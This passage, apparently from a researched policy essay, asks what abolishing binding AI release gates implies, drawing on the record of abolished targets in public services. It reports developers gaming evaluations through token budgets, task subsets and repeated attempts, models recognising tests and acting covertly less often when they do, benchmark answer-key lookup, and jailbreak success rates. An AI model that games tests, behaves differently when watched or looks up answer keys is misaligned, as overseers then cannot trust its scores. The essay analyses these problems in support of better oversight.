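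There is no federal equivalent. In a policy statement, OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and until then it supports state bills on independent assessment and standards for AI auditors. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The government can evidently stop a release, but companies cannot tell from any published test score when it will do so.

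### The missing data

No public data series yet shows what happens after a company withdraws a limit on test scores for releasing models. xAI comes closest, because it published dishonesty rates before and after it abolished its limit on them. But the test changed twice in the last three releases, so there is no trend to project. Each model also differs from the one before in its training, size and safeguards, any of which could change the score. Comparing xAI with another company would help only if that company had kept a similar limit and reported the same measure.

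SpaceXAI could fill part of the gap by running the original MASK test on Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, or by regrading its older models' answers with the new method. That would show whether dishonesty rose or fell after the limit was removed, but not whether removing it caused the change. Anthropic's pause commitment has no indicator to track, because it concerned a rare decision rather than a score that the company reports with every model.

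## What does the record of abolished targets imply for binding AI release gates?

Without data from AI companies, any forecast of what happens when a release gate is abolished has to rely on evidence from hospitals, schools and family doctors. Some of that evidence should apply to AI companies, but much of it may not, because a release gate differs from a waiting-time target in who sets it, how often it applies and what kind of harm it guards against.

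### What carries over

Recorded performance often fell after governments removed the consequences attached to a target, as it did among English family doctors after 2014 and in Welsh schools. A release gate relies on the same kind of pressure. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes staff, computing power and sometimes weeks of delay. Removing the gate would give a company less reason to do this work, because it could release the model without passing a test.

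How much effort a company would withdraw after a gate is removed depends on how much the gate had constrained it. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% against its own limit of 50%, so the limit can't have constrained the company much, and removing the limit in June 2026 probably changed little. Removing a gate that had delayed a release would be a bigger loss.

The public sector record also offers a hint about which safety work would decline first if an AI release gate were abolished. When family doctors' targets were removed, work that continued by default held up best. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents keeps running until someone switches it off, but a developer has to pay virologists again to attack each new model. Without the gate, the filter would probably stay in place, but the virologists' testing might stop. This is an analogy, and nobody has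 measured the effect in AI.

Organisations are also tempted to game scores near a threshold. English ambulance services had to "correct" their times to get them under eight minutes, but an AI company can get a safer-looking result within the rules by choosing how to run the test. Anterola and colleagues report that models did up to 59% better in a simulated attack on a company network when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The gains showed no sign of levelling off. A company that had promised to act once a model could carry out such an attack could therefore delay acting by testing the model with few tokens.

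The choice of questions also affects scores. On CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws, the best published success rate on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own set-up. Part of that gap must come from GPT-5.5 being a stronger model, but outsiders can't tell how much. OpenAI had no reason to inflate a score that counts as a warning, so the example shows only how far a result can move when the developer picks the conditions.

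### A few decisions, made by the companies that set the tests

When a hospital target is relaxed, many services each get slightly worse, and ministers can restore the target the following year, as they did with the 18-week limit in 2011. AI release decisions are few, and a single bad one could matter more than a small change in the average. It may also be irreversible. A company can withdraw a model if it keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers, but once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and remove the safety training.

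The effect of a release gate is also hard to study because there are few companies to compare. Minchin and colleagues estimated the effect of ending payments from 2,819 practices. Only twelve AI companies had published a safety policy by December 2025, and their models all differ.

The Welsh findings are credible largely because outside examiners marked the exams, whereas AI companies mostly test their own models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) limited answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries to 1 in 20, measured on an internal question set. The limit was still in force in April 2026, when xAI published its card for Grok 4.20. The card gives no answer rate for those queries, only a statement that the filter refuses "almost all direct requests", so readers can't check whether the model met the limit.

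Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that experience in other industries justifies outsiders' distrust of companies "checking their own homework". They want independent auditors with access to confidential information, and rules to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor. They think publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

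### Tests that stop measuring

England kept a threshold of 75% for urgent ambulance calls from 1996 into the 2000s, and it meant roughly the same thing throughout. AI benchmarks become outdated much faster. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to distinguish between them. xAI reported in August 2025 that Grok 4 solved 43% of the hacking challenges in Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had excluded Cybench from their list of useful indicators because top scores had reached about 93%.

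The harder test they chose instead, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, moved almost as quickly:

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A limit written in February around "no model completes the attack" would have been out of date by April. Something similar happened at xAI, whose first draft framework included example thresholds for tests of dangerous abilities. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Grok 4's hacking scores were well above those thresholds, and the final version left them out. So companies will routinely have to retire benchmark thresholds, whereas ministers could choose whether to retire their targets.

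A test can also fail through contamination, which happens when the questions or answers reach the model, for example through its training data, so that a high score no longer reflects ability. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a more active version, in which a model with web access recognises the benchmark and looks up the answer key, so its score partly measures its skill at finding the key.

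Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Hospitals similarly brought in extra staff for the weeks in which officials measured emergency waits. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. In randomly chosen pairs with one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best model 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best.

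That experiment measured what models can do when asked, not whether they act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* cites better evidence on behaviour, from OpenAI and the research group Apollo. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. This suggests that a model that passes an honesty test partly because it recognises the test would behave worse in use. The problem extends beyond the leading companies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

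Some tests are easy to recognize as tests. In one question from MASK, the test xAI uses for its dishonesty limit, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model's answer is probably weak evidence of whether it would deceive its developer.

### Rare harms and average scores

A hospital that treats 92% of patients on time has served most of them well, but for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the average matters much less than a single conversation in which the safeguards fail.

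Small tests can't rule out rare failures. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, a 2026 paper on driving sensors, explains that a tester needs about 3/α independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than a fraction α of the time. That means 59 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 20, about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000, and about three million for one in a million. Any failure during testing raises the number of trials needed. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which prompts written in an office may not.

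Attackers can also try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by a company that tests AI models, reported a 6.2% chance that a single attempt would get past the biological weapons safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would succeed 47% of the time. But they aren't independent, and an attacker who finds a method that works reliably can use it every time, as the LessWrong critic of xAI's framework points out.

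Rarity is less of a problem for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm, but about 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, which are frequent and individually small. They chose the assumptions behind these figures and left out AI's benefits to defenders. Still, the split suggests that an average refusal rate is a more sensible measure for fraud than for pathogens.

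A company could respond by requiring a model to pass many tests. This helps less than it seems to, because a flaw that one test misses may escape similar tests too. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect for a company screening candidate models, of which 100 are flawed for every good one. Each test wrongly passes a flawed model 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time. The company wants 99% of the models that pass to be good, and requires every model to pass every test:

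| How strongly the tests err together (correlation) | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

These calculations use assumed error rates, not measurements of any company's tests, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team uses 12 tests to screen 500 versions of a model, ten of which are good. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, the team should expect 0.4 flawed versions to get through. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the team should expect more than four.

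### Two hundred prompts

Suppose a company promises to release a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which was xAI's rule. The test has 200 prompts, so the model passes if it answers nine or fewer. The model would answer 7% of all the restricted queries that people might send, which breaks the rule.

On average the model will answer 14 of the 200 prompts, but the number varies with the prompts that happen to be in the test. The chance of nine or fewer is the sum of the binomial probabilities:

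P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(200−k), for k from 0 to 9

This comes to a 10.1% chance of passing on one attempt. If the company may make ten independent attempts and keep the best, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.899^10, or 65.5%.

| True answer rate | Prompts | Most answers allowed | Passes a single attempt | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 200 | 9 | 10% | 66% |
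| 7% | 1,000 | 49 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 4% | 200 | 9 | 72% | Almost always |

The last row shows why a company might repeat the test in good faith. A model that truly answers 4% of queries meets the rule but fails the test 28% of the time. After a failure, its developers would be right to think they had been unlucky, but the developers of the 7% model would think the same.

A company can make many attempts at a release gate without cheating. A training run can produce hundreds of versions of a model, and the company can test each version once until one passes. Repeating the same 200 prompts on one model is less dangerous, because most answers would come out the same way. Adjusting the model after each failure is more dangerous, because the model may learn to refuse those prompts and little else.

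The remedy is to set the number of prompts and attempts in advance and count every result. If the company had to combine all ten attempts, the limit would be 99 answers to 2,000 prompts, and the 7% model would almost never pass. xAI's rule did not specify either number.

### Should a score decide, prompt a review or support an argument?

Binding scores are attractive because anyone can check them. A stated limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues want companies to define how much risk they will accept. All twelve companies they assessed scored below 25% on doing so. The public sector record also supports attaching consequences to targets, most clearly in the comparison of hospital waits in England and Scotland.

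But English ministers imposed their targets on hospitals, whereas an AI company usually sets its own limit and has a strong incentive to choose an easy one. A pass also tends to become permission to release, so the 7% model would reach the public with a certificate that it meets the rule. For some dangers there is no good number. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for help with biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin.

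Using the score only to prompt a review avoids some of this, because a false alarm wastes a few days' work instead of blocking a product, so the threshold can be low. Anterola and colleagues propose that companies add safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated network attack even occasionally, on a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, but they say this should not decide release by itself. In April 2026 such a rule would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Instead, GPT-5.5 reached a level that required safeguards under OpenAI's framework, while Mythos Preview, which did better on the attack, triggered no requirement under Anthropic's framework because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic may still have taken precautions.

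Their rule has the same weakness as the 200 prompts. It applies once the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero, which takes only one completed attack. A model with a 5% success rate will fail all ten of its trials 60% of the time and escape the rule. With 59 trials, it would escape only 5% of the time. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate for models that do succeed. A result of 2 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times in 10 in an early evaluation and 6 times in 10 in a later one.

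The more serious objection is that a review may change nothing. Stays in New Zealand's emergency departments got shorter when boards faced only bad publicity and a call from the minister, so a consequence doesn't have to be a fine. But those boards answered to someone outside the hospital. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no existing body can enforce a common limit on AI companies, and a review that a company conducts in private brings neither bad publicity nor pressure from a minister.

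A safety case can cover factors that a benchmark score leaves out, and an important one is who gets access to the model. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, a company would have to cut harmful use of a Mythos-level model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. A benchmark score can't show whether identity checks and monitoring achieve that, so judging it takes argument and audit. A safety case also has no fixed pass mark, so it remains usable when a benchmark saturates.

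A safety case still needs evidence, and Li and colleagues note that evaluations supply most of it, so test awareness and contamination can weaken a safety case as easily as they can weaken a pass mark. Vague criteria are also a problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes even the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Similarly, when one English police force dropped its targets, many staff were left unsure what they were working towards.

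A bad score should therefore probably block the release or force a review with a published outcome, while a good score should count only as one piece of evidence in the safety case. Under that rule, the company would still have to make the rest of the case after the 7% model's lucky pass. People outside the company would need to judge that case, and they can't yet do so with full confidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits and say that the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

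### Conditions for retiring a gate

Benchmarks become less useful over time, so companies will need to retire gates even if everyone involved is conscientious. The public-sector record suggests four conditions for doing this safely. Each is supported by some evidence from public services, but applying them to AI is reasoning by analogy.

A company should keep measuring after it abolishes a limit. There is strong evidence that this makes harm visible. Researchers could estimate what Scotland lost by abolishing payments to family doctors only because Scotland kept collecting some of the data, and a gap in reporting at 14 English emergency departments still complicates the national series. There is much less evidence that measurement prevents harm, since Scottish performance fell anyway. For AI, the old test should run unchanged alongside its successor for a while. SpaceXAI instead changed how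 it graded MASK, so scores from before and after the change weren't comparable when outsiders most needed to compare them. Even a saturated test is worth keeping if it covers refusals, because it would still show a drop from refusing every request to refusing 90%.

Measurement has to continue for more than one release after a gate is removed. In the trial of diabetes payments, the gains began to shrink only after six months, and Welsh pupils showed no measurable loss until four years after the announcement. Any estimate of how many model releases correspond to four school years would be a guess, but a single good result soon after a gate's removal would be weak reassurance.

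Publishing the results matters too. The evidence for this is fairly good where readers can hurt the provider, as they could with the Welsh league tables, but it is unknown whether customers or regulators would punish an AI company in the same way. It would help if someone other than the developer published the results. Gray Swan, which had 78 model reports online in November 2026, keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its figures continue whatever a developer decides about its own limits.

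A company should publish its corrections and the reasons for them along with its scores. SpaceXAI revised its Grok 4.6 card five days after publishing it and listed MASK among the corrected results. This is good practice, although the list doesn't give the old figures.

Moderate evidence supports naming a replacement before removing the old gate, since family doctors' care mostly held up where another payment still covered the work. By contrast, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced two numbers with an overall judgement, and Anthropic named no replacement for its cyberattack category.

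Better still, a company could state in the gate itself when the gate will end. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions fail, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A release limit could work the same way, for instance by lapsing once the best models score above 90%, but only after its successor has been in force for two releases. These numbers are arbitrary, but the company should choose them before it knows which of its models they would affect.

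Staggering the change has the weakest support. US veterans' hospitals dropped seven bonuses over two years, and England tried its new emergency care measures at 14 trusts first. In both cases the partial change made the effect easier to study, but there is no evidence that it reduced the harm. AI has too few companies and releases for a staggered withdrawal to produce a clean estimate of the effect. It would mainly limit the damage from a mistake. A company could drop a limit first for a model that only vetted customers can use, or drop the limit on one kind of danger while keeping the others. It could then restore the limit if outside testers found that the safeguards had become easier to break.
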